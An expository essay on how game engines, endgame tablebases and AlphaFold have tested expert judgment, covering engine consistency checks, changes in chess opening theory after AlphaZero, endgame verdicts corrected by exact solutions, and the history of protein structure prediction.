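Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero this way. It is a superhuman chess engine that learned by self-play, and its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations differed by more than a given amount when they should have matched.

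| Change to the position | Positions tested | Gap over 0.05 | Gap over 0.25 | Gap over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

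Leela was therefore consistent most of the time, and many of the small gaps are harmless. Some drift after a recommended move is normal because uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on. The rate for rotated boards is high partly because the researchers compared several versions of each position and recorded the largest gap.

But the rare large gaps are real errors. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it gave Black 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

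These tests used 400 search steps per evaluation. Using eight times as many steps reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish, a superhuman engine with a different kind of search, also failed every type of check in some positions. When Fluri and colleagues searched for boards that Leela would evaluate inconsistently, they found up to nine times as many serious failures as they did by random sampling. Failure rates on ordinary positions are therefore a poor guide to the worst cases.

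Language models do much worse on similar checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared their evaluations of chess positions before and after swapping the colours, mirroring the board or changing the notation. The share of pairs in which the two evaluations differed by more than the value of three pawns ranged from 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

An evaluation can pass a consistency check and still be wrong, because a program that overrates rings may overrate them equally in every rotation of the board. Following the evaluation from move to move would have been a better way to catch KataGo's errors. In one game on the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning dropped from 91% to below 1% between two of its turns and was back above 99% two turns later. A user who saw these swings would know not to trust the estimates, even without understanding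 rings.

### When to call a human judgment wrong

An exact solution or a proof should override any program's evaluation, because even programs that almost always win can be far from perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) gives the example of awari, a game in which players sow and capture seeds. After researchers solved the game exactly, two programs that had seemed nearly perfect turned out to have chosen correctly only 82% and 87% of the time.

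For most positions there is no exact answer. A human judgment should then count as wrong only if a program scores it as clearly worse and the verdict passes three tests:

- Independently trained programs agree. They should differ in how they learned as well as in who built them. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three other programs that learned by self-play, misjudge rings much as KataGo does. Their agreement is weak evidence for the same reason as agreement among professionals who studied the same textbooks.
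- The verdict survives deeper search. KataGo's opening books, which store very large searches of small boards, show why this matters. An update in February 2026 changed the verdict on some 9-by-9 lines from a draw to a win or loss, or the reverse, while the main 7-by-7 lines stayed the same as that book grew fiftyfold. But more search may not help where training was thin. *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2021), a study of a famously hard Go problem, found errors in about half of a series of KataGo's self-play games from one unusual position, and more search did not reliably mean fewer mistakes.
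- The results agree when the position is played out. A contributor to *Opening study with KataGo* suggests distrusting an estimate if it differs from the results of many games by more than their margin of error. With 400 games, that margin is about five percentage points either way. If one program plays both sides, neither side will exploit a blind spot they share, so some of the games need a different opponent, ideally one looking for a refutation.

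The early 3-3 invasion meets this standard fairly well, since AlphaGo kept choosing it against an equally strong opponent and professionals have had years to look for a refutation. But if a program has had no special training on an obscure line of the flying dagger, its evaluation of that line would not be enough to show that a professional is wrong.

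## Chess openings: how much of human theory survived

Most of the opening theory that people had built up over centuries survived AlphaZero, the self-taught program that beat the leading chess engine Stockfish in 2017, although people often say the program overturned it. AlphaZero arrived at many of the openings people already played, and some of the best-known changes in theory had started years before it existed.

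### Engines before AlphaZero

Opening theory is players' shared analysis of how to play the first moves of a game. Players study opening positions in advance and memorise fixed sequences, called lines (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023, *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*). This stops working after about eight to ten moves by each side, because positions no longer recur often enough.

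Verdicts in opening theory are usually mild. Many experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, nearly every respectable opening keeps the draw and is therefore not an error in the strict sense of changing the result. Players who call a defence "slightly worse" mean that Black will have more trouble drawing. An engine can revise such a judgment, but proving it wrong is much harder than proving that a move is a blunder.

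Machines have also long influenced these verdicts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and elite players soon had strong engines on their own computers. According to Lappo and colleagues, players could then find the best reply in a position in seconds rather than hours or days. By 2017, opening theory contained about twenty years of engine analysis, so where AlphaZero's choices differed from it, they differed from a mix of human and machine judgment.

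Bilalić and Vaci, in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, examined 2.8 million decisions by elite players and found that their play improved substantially twice over four decades. The first improvement came with personal computers and the internet in the late 1990s, and the second with neural-network engines. The timing alone doesn't show that the machines caused these improvements, but it makes it hard to name a single date when machine theory replaced human theory. Go professionals, by contrast, had no program stronger than themselves until AlphaGo, and their play changed abruptly after it appeared.

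The older engines were also a poor independent check on human theory, because some agreement with grandmasters was built in. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that these engines judged positions by features that grandmasters had designed, whereas AlphaZero started with only the rules.

### What AlphaZero worked out for itself

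In chess notation, columns run from a to h and rows from 1 to 8. N, B and Q stand for knight, bishop and queen, x marks a capture, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. So 1.e4 advances the pawn in front of White's king two squares, and 1...e5 is Black's matching reply.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed AlphaZero's neural network through a million training steps. They recorded the probability it gave to each move before any search. At first the network treated all legal moves as about equally likely. It learned roughly what the pieces are worth between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and then, between steps 25,000 and 60,000, it settled on a recognisable set of openings:

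- White's most traditional first moves, 1.e4 and 1.d4, became prominent within about 30,000 steps.
- Black's four main human replies to 1.e4 (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) went from 20% of the total probability to 80%.
- After 1.e4 e5, the network briefly favoured 2.d4 as well as 2.Nf3, then dropped 2.d4. Human players also prefer 2.Nf3.

Human players moved in the opposite direction over time, from few openings to many. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of move $i$. An entropy of $H$ corresponds to $2^H$ equally popular moves.

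| | Entropy at first | Entropy later | Equally popular moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 and late twentieth century | 0.33 bits | 1.87 bits | 1.3, rising to 3.7 |
| AlphaZero, start and end of training | 4.32 bits | 2.86 bits | 20, falling to 7.3 |

The contrast is partly an artefact. An untrained network has to start near 20 because White has 20 legal first moves. The earliest human figure comes from only 135 recorded games. AlphaZero's training also adds random variation to its play, so 7.3 overstates how varied its preferences were. For similar reasons, McGrath and colleagues (2022) warn in the journal version of their paper against reading much into the network's late preference for 1.d4.

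Silver and colleagues examined the 12 openings that people played most often in an online database, each more than 100,000 times. AlphaZero discovered each one independently and played it frequently during training. This is good evidence that the popular openings aren't just customs, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. It is weaker evidence that AlphaZero still favored all 12 by the end of training, because a move can be common at one stage and rare later, as 2.d4 was.

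Similar moves may also have different reasons behind them. McGrath and colleagues found that piece values estimated from AlphaZero's evaluations were close to the textbook ones, and that they could predict many human concepts from the network's internal activity. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level and found that its early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, while its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. Self-play led to many of the same openings, but we can't conclude that it led to the same understanding of them.

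### Judgments that did change

Three revisions are easy to trace.

| Opening | Moves | Older judgment | Newer judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Defence | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 Nf6 | Slightly worse for Black than 3...a6 | About as good as 3...a6 |
| Caro-Kann Defence | 1.e4 c6 2.d4 d5, then 3.exd5 or 3.e5 | 3.exd5 is a good choice | 3.e5 is stronger, and 3.exd5 lets Black equalise |
| Najdorf Sicilian | 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4; Black's pawn and then White's knight capture on d4; then 4...Nf6 5.Nc3 a6 6.h3 | 6.h3 is a sideline | 6.h3 is a serious alternative to the main moves |

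Players once judged the Berlin Defence slightly bad for Black, but they corrected that judgment well before AlphaZero. Vladimir Kramnik used the defence to win the world championship from Kasparov in 2000, and other leading players took it up. According to McGrath and colleagues, who include Kramnik, players took a long time to find effective ways of handling Black's position. The early misjudgment therefore seems to have come from how much search it took to find good play for Black.

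AlphaZero didn't settle which reply is better. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the Berlin move probabilities of 93% and 89%, and the other two gave 3...a6 probabilities of 89% and 86%. McGrath and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the moves are about equal. A strong preference need not mean that a move is much better, because training pushes the network toward whichever move the search picks more often, even if that move is only slightly better or no better. An opening that AlphaZero rarely plays may therefore still be sound.

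Engines seem to have had more influence in the Caro-Kann. Lappo and colleagues report that 3.exd5 became less common as players lost with it, and that engine analysis now favours 3.e5.

The Najdorf example is part of a wider change in how players use the rook's pawns, which start on the edges of the board. Here 6.h3 prepares to advance the neighbouring pawn to g4 and gain space on the side where Black usually puts the king. Beginners learn to bring out their pieces and fight for the centre, and by that standard an early push at the edge looks like a wasted move. Lappo and colleagues credit strong engines with popularising such moves over the past decade. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan devote a chapter of *Game Changer*, their book on AlphaZero, to "the march of the rook's pawn" as a way of attacking the king. Bobby Fischer was already playing 6.h3 in 1962, but other players take it more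 seriously now.

There is little evidence for another common claim among players, that engines have lowered the standing of the King's Indian Defence (1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 g6 3.Nc3 Bg7 4.e4 d6). Black lets White build a large pawn centre and attacks it later. The older view was that this counterattack makes up for White's extra space, and the newer view is supposedly that it doesn't quite. But when Kramnik chose sharp openings for a test of AlphaZero in 2021, he included the King's Indian, and McGrath and colleagues say the chosen lines were considered equal.

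Engine scores don't show the King's Indian to be unusually bad either. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) lists Stockfish 16 evaluations, in pawns, of positions taken from engine tournaments. White's advantage was 0.62 in a King's Indian position, compared with 0.63 in a French Defence, 0.67 in a Sicilian and 0.47 in a Queen's Gambit Declined. But one position can't represent a whole opening, since a second French position in the same list scored only 0.14. Engine tournaments also tend to use unbalanced lines to avoid too many draws, so these scores probably exaggerate White's usual advantage. To show that the King's Indian is worse, someone would have to compare the best lines for both sides in each opening.

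### What players copy

A move's popularity is an imperfect guide to what players think of it, because players also copy each other. Lappo and colleagues tried to separate different kinds of copying in 3.45 million games played from 1971 to 2019 by players of roughly master strength or better.

Take a position that players reach every year. Let $x_i$ be the number of games this year in which they chose move $i$, and $p_i$ its share. In the model, the move's expected share next year is proportional to

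$$x_i \times f_i(p_i) \times e^{\beta_i \cdot y_i}.$$

With only the first factor, players would repeat last year's mix of moves, apart from chance variation. The second factor, $f_i$, measures any further effect of a move's popularity. If $f_i$ rises with $p_i$, players choose common moves more often than their existing share would predict, which is conformity, and if it falls, they favour rare moves, which is anti-conformity.

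The last factor contains three further facts about the move, $y_i$, and a weight for each, $\beta_i$. The first is the move's average result among all players. A large weight on it means players copy successful moves ("success bias"). The other two are the move's average result among the year's top 50 players and how often those players choose it. Large weights on these mean others copy these elite players ("prestige bias").

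Lappo and colleagues fitted the model to three positions and found something different in each:

- Black's two main replies to 1.d4 are 1...d5 and 1...Nf6. Both tended to gain ground when they were less common and lose it when they were more common. For 1...d5, popularity shifted the probability of the move by up to 1.9 percentage points from one year to the next. Results and the choices of top players had no clear effect.
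- In the Caro-Kann, the results of 3.exd5 did influence how many people played it, so there was success bias.
- In the Najdorf, 6.h3 gained ground however popular it already was, and good results among the top 50 players predicted further growth.

Anti-conformity was common, and there was no significant success bias for many moves, even though players can look up which moves have been winning. One reason may be that players prepare for particular opponents. They can search a database for an opponent's past choices and check replies to them with an engine. The opponent does the same, and is most likely to have studied the popular lines. A rarer move that is nearly as strong gives up little, and it may leave the opponent to solve problems at the board.

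An example shows why this would produce both findings. Suppose White can choose between moves A and B. Against a prepared opponent, A scores 54% on average and B scores 53%. An unprepared opponent makes enough mistakes to add 4 percentage points to either score. If the chance that an opponent has prepared for a move equals its share of recent games, and A's share is $p$, then A scores $54 + 4(1-p)$ and B scores $53 + 4p$. These are equal when $p$ is 62.5%. If A becomes more popular than that, B scores better and players have a reason to switch. At the balance point both moves score 55.5%, so players can't tell from the results that A is the stronger move, and they can't improve their scores by copying whatever has been winning.

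The statistical evidence is less clear than the example. It covers only three positions, and the popularity of 1...d5 changed direction only once, rising until about 2005 and then falling. The effect of anything else that changed around then, such as new analysis, could look like a reaction to popularity. The model also doesn't separate blind imitation from learning. A player who sees a champion win with 6.h3, checks it with an engine and adopts it looks the same in these data as one who copies the champion without checking.

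Still, the incentive to surprise opponents makes it less likely that conformity alone would keep a good opening move out of use for long. Beheim and colleagues found the opposite tendency in Go, where professionals were more likely to choose a first move if it was popular. Lappo and colleagues suggest this is because Go has many more possible openings, which makes preparing one particular position less useful, and because computers reached human level in Go much later. Even in chess, the incentive mainly encourages players to try moves they already consider nearly equal. It does much less to encourage a move that everyone thinks is bad, since hardly anyone will spend time preparing it.

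### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best direct evidence on whether players can learn anything new from engines is the experiment in which four grandmasters looked for AlphaZero's moves, studied its solutions and then tried new positions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2023 paper, gives the scores as counts.

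| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

To find ideas worth teaching, the researchers compared the line AlphaZero chose in a position with lines its search had rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen line. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept and used other positions where it explained AlphaZero's choice as the puzzles.

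The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. The student had to disagree with the full version on most of the puzzles at first, then improve on unseen ones after training on examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of those left, because patterns from human games accounted for them too well.

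The grandmasters worked on 13 concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each stage. Their scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles, and with eight rises and two falls, the standard error must be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, so luck is not the most likely explanation.

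It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have taught them specific ideas, or may just have prompted them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unobvious ideas. The weaker program learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions, but the researchers didn't make that comparison with people.

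The participants were also unusual among grandmasters. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, they were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The first three have held world titles, and Kramnik had already studied games between early versions of AlphaZero for McGrath and colleagues.

The same post questions whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts in the first place. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural developing move 9.Be3. AlphaZero's line was 9.Bg5, which provokes the pawn move 9...h6, followed by the bishop's retreat to e3. The two lines reach the same position, except that AlphaZero's has Black's pawn on h6 instead of h7. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but losing if it is on h7.

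Every strong player knows the idea of provoking a weakness, but it is hard to see several moves ahead that this weakness makes a queen sacrifice work. The blogger suspects that grandmasters miss such moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, not because they lack the idea.

Both explanations may be partly right. Studying a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a grandmaster much better at calculating, so the higher scores suggest that some of the difficulty lay in knowing where to look. But after the lesson the four still got 27 of the 51 new positions wrong, even though those positions came from concepts that had passed a test for being easy to teach. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The best players can probably learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from a few examples, but the experiment was too small and too selective to estimate how much they can learn.

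## Chess endgames: expert judgment against exact answers

Programmers have solved every chess endgame with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings. Their tablebases list the result of each position with perfect play. Analysts had published firm verdicts on many of these endgames long before that, so we can compare old expert opinion with the exact answer, which is possible in few other fields.

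### Working backwards from checkmate

An engine looks forward from the position on the board. It follows possible moves until it runs out of time and then estimates who is better. A program that builds a tablebase starts from the other end:

1. It lists every arrangement of the chosen pieces, with each side to move, and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move.
2. It finds every position with a move that leaves the opponent in a lost position, and marks it as won.
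3. It finds every position in which all legal moves leave the opponent in a won position, and marks it as lost.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, which uncovers longer and longer wins, until a round adds nothing new. Neither side can force a win in the remaining positions, so they are draws.

A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so programmers have to solve the smaller endings first.

Tablebase results are exact, so a win in sixty moves is as certain as a win in one. Engines are weakest in such long wins. Müller and Haworth (2013) found in *Rook versus Bishop* that engines without tablebases still missed some wins in endings with only a few pieces.

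The main limit on tablebases is size. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, counted about 30 million positions for queen against two bishops with one side to move, after merging mirror images. Programming errors are also possible, and the only check they knew was to build a second tablebase from scratch and compare the two. An early six-piece tablebase contained a few errors, though only in rare positions.

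### Two bishops against a knight

In the nineteenth century, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz described a defence for a king and knight against a king and two bishops. The knight stands one square diagonally in from a corner, with its king beside it. For more than a hundred years, chess theorists believed that a defender who reached this position would draw.

In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed the whole ending. The bishops win from almost every position, including the one that Kling and Horwitz recommended, but they can need up to 66 moves to capture the knight.

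Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the long wins that computers found caused a problem for tournaments. FIDE, the international chess federation, had long allowed extra moves in a few endings. In 1989 it added two bishops against a knight to the list and set the limit at 75 moves. Computers kept finding longer wins, often with moves that made no sense to people and in positions that hardly ever occur, and in 1992 FIDE went back to fifty moves for every ending. A limit that covered every known win would have become absurdly high. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) reported a win that takes 243 moves, and by 2008 the record was 517.

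The old verdict was therefore wrong about whether the bishops can force a win, but less wrong as advice to a tournament player. Where the bishops need more than fifty moves, a defender who plays well can still claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. A tablebase that ignores this rule lists these positions as wins, so using it to grade experts would count some sound practical judgments as errors.

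### Why analysts missed the win

The length of the win can't fully explain why experts misjudged it. In 1847 Howard Staunton correctly judged that two bishops and a knight normally beat a rook. He didn't need to calculate the longest win to do this, which takes 68 moves.

The difference may be that two bishops against a knight had a well-known defence that looked solid. An analyst who found no way to break it after twenty or thirty moves had a good reason to stop. Continuing also offered little reward, because the ending is rare and a win that took more than fifty moves would usually have been useless in a tournament.

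Few analysts suspected a win, perhaps because later authors trusted Kling and Horwitz too readily. But conformity doesn't explain why the win was so hard to find. The experience of people who studied the computer's solution suggests that even a sceptic would have had great trouble proving Kling and Horwitz wrong.

Müller and Haworth say that computers have very rarely overturned a major verdict in endgame theory. The table includes some famous reversals and two old judgments that proved correct, so it doesn't show how often experts were right.

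| Ending | Earlier judgment | Exact result, ignoring the fifty-move rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two bishops against a knight | Draw with the Kling and Horwitz defence | Win, in up to 66 moves |
| Queen against two bishops | Draw | Usually a win, in up to 71 moves |
| Queen and two pawns (on the g- and h-files) against a queen | Win | Usually a draw if the defending king is well placed |
| Two bishops and a knight against a rook | Win | Usually a win, in up to 68 moves |
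| Bishop and two knights against a rook | Draw | Usually a draw |

Analysts missed wins that took too many moves for them to see, and they also wrongly assumed that two extra pawns must be enough to win.

Tablebases can also correct verdicts on positions with too many pieces for them to cover. In a 1989 game between Sergei Tiviakov and Korsunsky, White had a rook and two pawns against a bishop and two pawns, or eight pieces including the kings. Endgame theorists considered Black's set-up a fortress, a position that the stronger side can't break into, and Müller, a grandmaster and endgame author, had said so many times. In 2012 Jonathan Hawkins pointed out that White wins. One method is to exchange a pair of pawns. This appears to reduce White's winning chances, but it leads to a six-piece ending that the tablebase shows is won.

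Tiviakov had in fact won the game. Theorists presumably blamed Korsunsky's defence, and a single result gave them little reason not to.

### What predicts a blunder

Verdicts in books come from a few analysts. Anderson and colleagues studied the decisions of ordinary players and professionals by searching about 200 million online games and a million international tournament games for positions with at most six pieces. They called a move a blunder if it worsened the tablebase result, so they left out lost positions, where no move can make the result worse.

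Their basic measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a position has $n$ legal moves and $b$ of them are blunders, its "blunder potential" is

$$\beta = \frac{b}{n}.$$

This is the chance that someone who moved at random would blunder. Real players do much better, and a simple model describes roughly how much. Suppose a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The blunder rate is then

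$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}.$$

The best fit was $c \approx 15$ for the online players and $c \approx 100$ for the tournament players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the model predicts that online players will blunder 6% of the time and tournament players 1%. If 19 out of 20 legal moves are blunders, the predictions rise to 56% and 16%.

The difficulty of a position affected error rates more than large differences in skill did. Among online players, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential raised the error rate by more than a drop of 600 rating points did. A player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97% of the points in a match. Tournament players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than online players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

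Anderson and colleagues then trained a model to predict whether a player would blunder. They used 600,000 decisions from online games, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
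| All of the above | 75% |

Skill still matters. How well a factor predicts errors depends on how much it varies in the sample, and these positions varied widely in difficulty, from almost harmless to very dangerous. In a separate test on 25 common positions, the researchers held difficulty constant by making predictions for one position at a time. In that test, 62% of predictions based on ratings were correct, compared with 54% of those based on time.

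People are also imperfect judges of where others will go wrong. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions and picked the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because the model's measures of difficulty came from the tablebase.

These results show that errors are concentrated in certain positions, but not that players share them. If one player in ten blunders in such a position, a majority vote among ten players would nearly always avoid the blunder.

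### Positions where better players do no better

Some positions occurred thousands of times in the online games, so Anderson and colleagues could plot the blunder rate against players' ratings for individual positions. In several positions, higher-rated players blundered more often, and in several others the rate stayed about the same across ratings. The stronger players may have been following a rule of thumb that fails in these positions. A beginner who had never learned the rule might play the right move because it looks natural.

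Endgame books contain rules that could discourage players from looking for a win that exists. Reuben Fine's *Basic Chess Endings* (1941) taught that, without pawns, a player generally has to be at least a rook ahead to win. Two bishops against a knight is an exception, because the bishops can win with an advantage of less than a rook. The 2003 edition still repeated the rule, twenty years after Thompson's result.

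But nobody has shown that a rule like this caused the errors in the online games. Stronger players also face stronger opponents and might reach these endings with less time left, and the plots for single positions don't adjust for time on the clock. Knowing which wrong moves the players chose would help. If nearly all the stronger players made the same mistake, a shared rule would be the likely cause, while a variety of mistakes would suggest they were rushing.

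If shared knowledge is the cause, choosing better players would not solve the problem. A panel of higher-rated players would do no better in positions where the error rate stays flat as rating increases, and worse in those where it rises. But the evidence comes from amateurs in three-minute games, so it doesn't show that grandmasters have similar blind spots.

### Errors that remain after the answer is public

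Once a tablebase solves an ending, nobody has anything to gain by repeating the old verdict. Experts accept the new one quickly, but many still can't play the ending correctly. These errors in play are the clearest evidence of a cognitive limit, though some also reflect a lack of study.

Queen against rook is a good example because experts correctly believed that the queen wins. An 1895 book devoted 130 pages to the ending. With perfect play, the queen's side needs at most 31 moves to win the rook or give checkmate. But some defences are very hard to break, and the winning move can be a retreat that seems to lose progress.

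In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne played queen against rook, with the queen, against a computer that defended using a tablebase. After 45 moves he realised that he could not win within the fifty-move limit. He studied the ending, tried again from a different position later that month, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. A few weeks of study helped him a lot, which suggests that part of the difficulty had been the effort of searching for the right moves.

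Elite players were still failing to win with queen against rook long after the solution was available. In 2001 Peter Svidler had a queen against Boris Gelfand's rook in a position he could have won in 13 moves, but the game ended in a draw under the fifty-move rule. In 2006 Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko reached the same position with colours reversed and also drew. The players may never have studied the position, since the ending is rare and they had openings to prepare.

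Players can do very well when they have time to prepare. In a 1979 game, Jan Timman had a rook and pawn against Dragoljub Velimirović's bishop and pawn. The game stopped overnight more than once, so both players could use published analysis, and another grandmaster helped Timman. At one point Timman was 36 moves from winning the pawn or the bishop with perfect play. Müller and Haworth report that over the next 35 moves neither side gave away more than nine moves compared with perfect play.

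Two bishops against a knight has been harder to learn. John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied it with the help of Thompson's tablebase, but when researchers tested him, he had mastered only part of it. He knew that the bishops win, could look up the exact answer to any position, and had every reason to want to understand the endgame, so conformity and the effort of searching are poor explanations for what he still got wrong. But he was only one person, and others might have learned more.

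A tablebase gives the right move in each of millions of positions, but no reasons. People can't memorise that many moves, so they need a manageable set of rules that produces them. Michie and Hayes-Michie suspected that in some endings a human expert could not discover such rules unaided. They hoped a program could extract concepts from the tablebase and teach them to people. By the end of 1988 they were still using their software on the much simpler problem of learning which positions with a king and rook against a king are legal.

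Michie and Hayes-Michie also sent thirteen grandmasters a perfectly played 71-move win with a queen against two bishops and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments stay private. The researchers thought the complexity had put the other ten off, but those ten may simply have been busy.

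## Protein structure: what AlphaFold did and did not overturn

Structural biologists check a predicted protein shape against a published experimental result, which is partly a measurement and partly an expert's interpretation of it. They have no equivalent of a chess tablebase, which makes it hard to say what AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has shown about experts. People who say it proved experts wrong could mean that they misunderstood the physics of folding, misjudged how and when prediction would succeed, or published incorrect structures. The evidence is different for each claim.

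### How researchers find a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, drawn from 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Researchers can read the amino acid sequence cheaply from the gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. The classical protein folding problem is to compute the shape from the sequence.

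In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and calculate a map of where its electrons are. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they combine images of many frozen copies of the protein into a similar map. In either case, someone then fits the protein chain into the map and decides which amino acid goes where. The difficulty depends on the map's resolution, measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. The side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids, are usually easy to recognise at 1.5 Å, but many are vague bulges at 4 Å. A third method, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), gives information about which atoms are close together when the protein is in solution.

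The finished structures go into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which has more than 200,000 entries.

### A blind test of prediction

In the early 1990s several groups reported success at predicting protein structures, but some of them may have already known the answers. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how this led to CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Entrants send in predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental structures without knowing who made each prediction.

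The main score, GDT_TS, looks at the central carbon atom of each amino acid. After laying the prediction over the experimental structure, the assessors calculate

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4},$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of these atoms that lie within $d$ Å of their experimental positions. If 60% are within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 85. Roughly, a score of 20 is no better than random, 50 means that the overall shape is right, and above 80 more and more of the details are right too. Experiments have errors of their own, so even a perfect method would rarely score 100. The CASP organisers had expected the practical limit to be about 90.

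### The physics of folding

Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme can regain its shape without help from the rest of the cell. Biologists concluded that a protein's sequence largely determines its structure. AlphaFold's success supports this principle, because a program could hardly predict shapes so accurately from sequences that did not determine them.

One objection is that AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins, which play no part when a protein folds. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' overview of the 2020 contest, found that related sequences mattered less than they used to. Among the hardest proteins, the best predictions were no less accurate when few related sequences were available. But DeepMind's larger tests found that accuracy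 fell with fewer than about 30 related sequences, though some predictions from a single sequence were still very good.

One influential idea about protein folding was wrong, but AlphaFold did not refute it. A 1968 paper argued that a protein has far too many possible shapes to find the right one by chance, so its sequence must also specify a particular route to that shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call this argument fallacious. A protein's energy falls as it folds, which is enough to guide it to the right shape, and biologists have designed many proteins that fold without planning a route for them. Critics had made these points before AlphaFold, which predicts only the final shape, not how the protein reaches it.

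An accurate prediction also doesn't mean that the program has learned the physics. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold correctly modelled the parts of some proteins that hold a zinc atom or a haem group, even though its calculation included neither. It had presumably learned what such sites look like.

### What researchers expected

Experts were much less accurate about the future of their own field. In the first CASP, predictions for proteins without a known relative were essentially random. Progress was slow, and after 2002 nearly stopped for over a decade. According to Lupas and colleagues, some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

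The next advance came from comparing the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins. If two positions in a protein touch, a mutation at one often goes with a mutation at the other, so these sequences contain hints about which positions are in contact. Researchers had proposed using these hints in 1994, but from 2000 to 2014 only about 20% of the most confident long-range contact predictions in CASP were correct. Better statistical methods raised that share to nearly 50% in 2016, and deep learning raised it to about 70% in 2018.

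DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13. The best scores on hard proteins rose from about 40 to over 60, and AlphaFold made the best prediction for about a third of all targets. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher who had also entered, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the field might reliably predict overall shapes in about four years if the trend continued, but that he saw no real reason to expect this without new ideas. The team behind the protein-folding game Foldit wrote in a post, *AlphaFold*, that the problem was "still far from 'solved.'"

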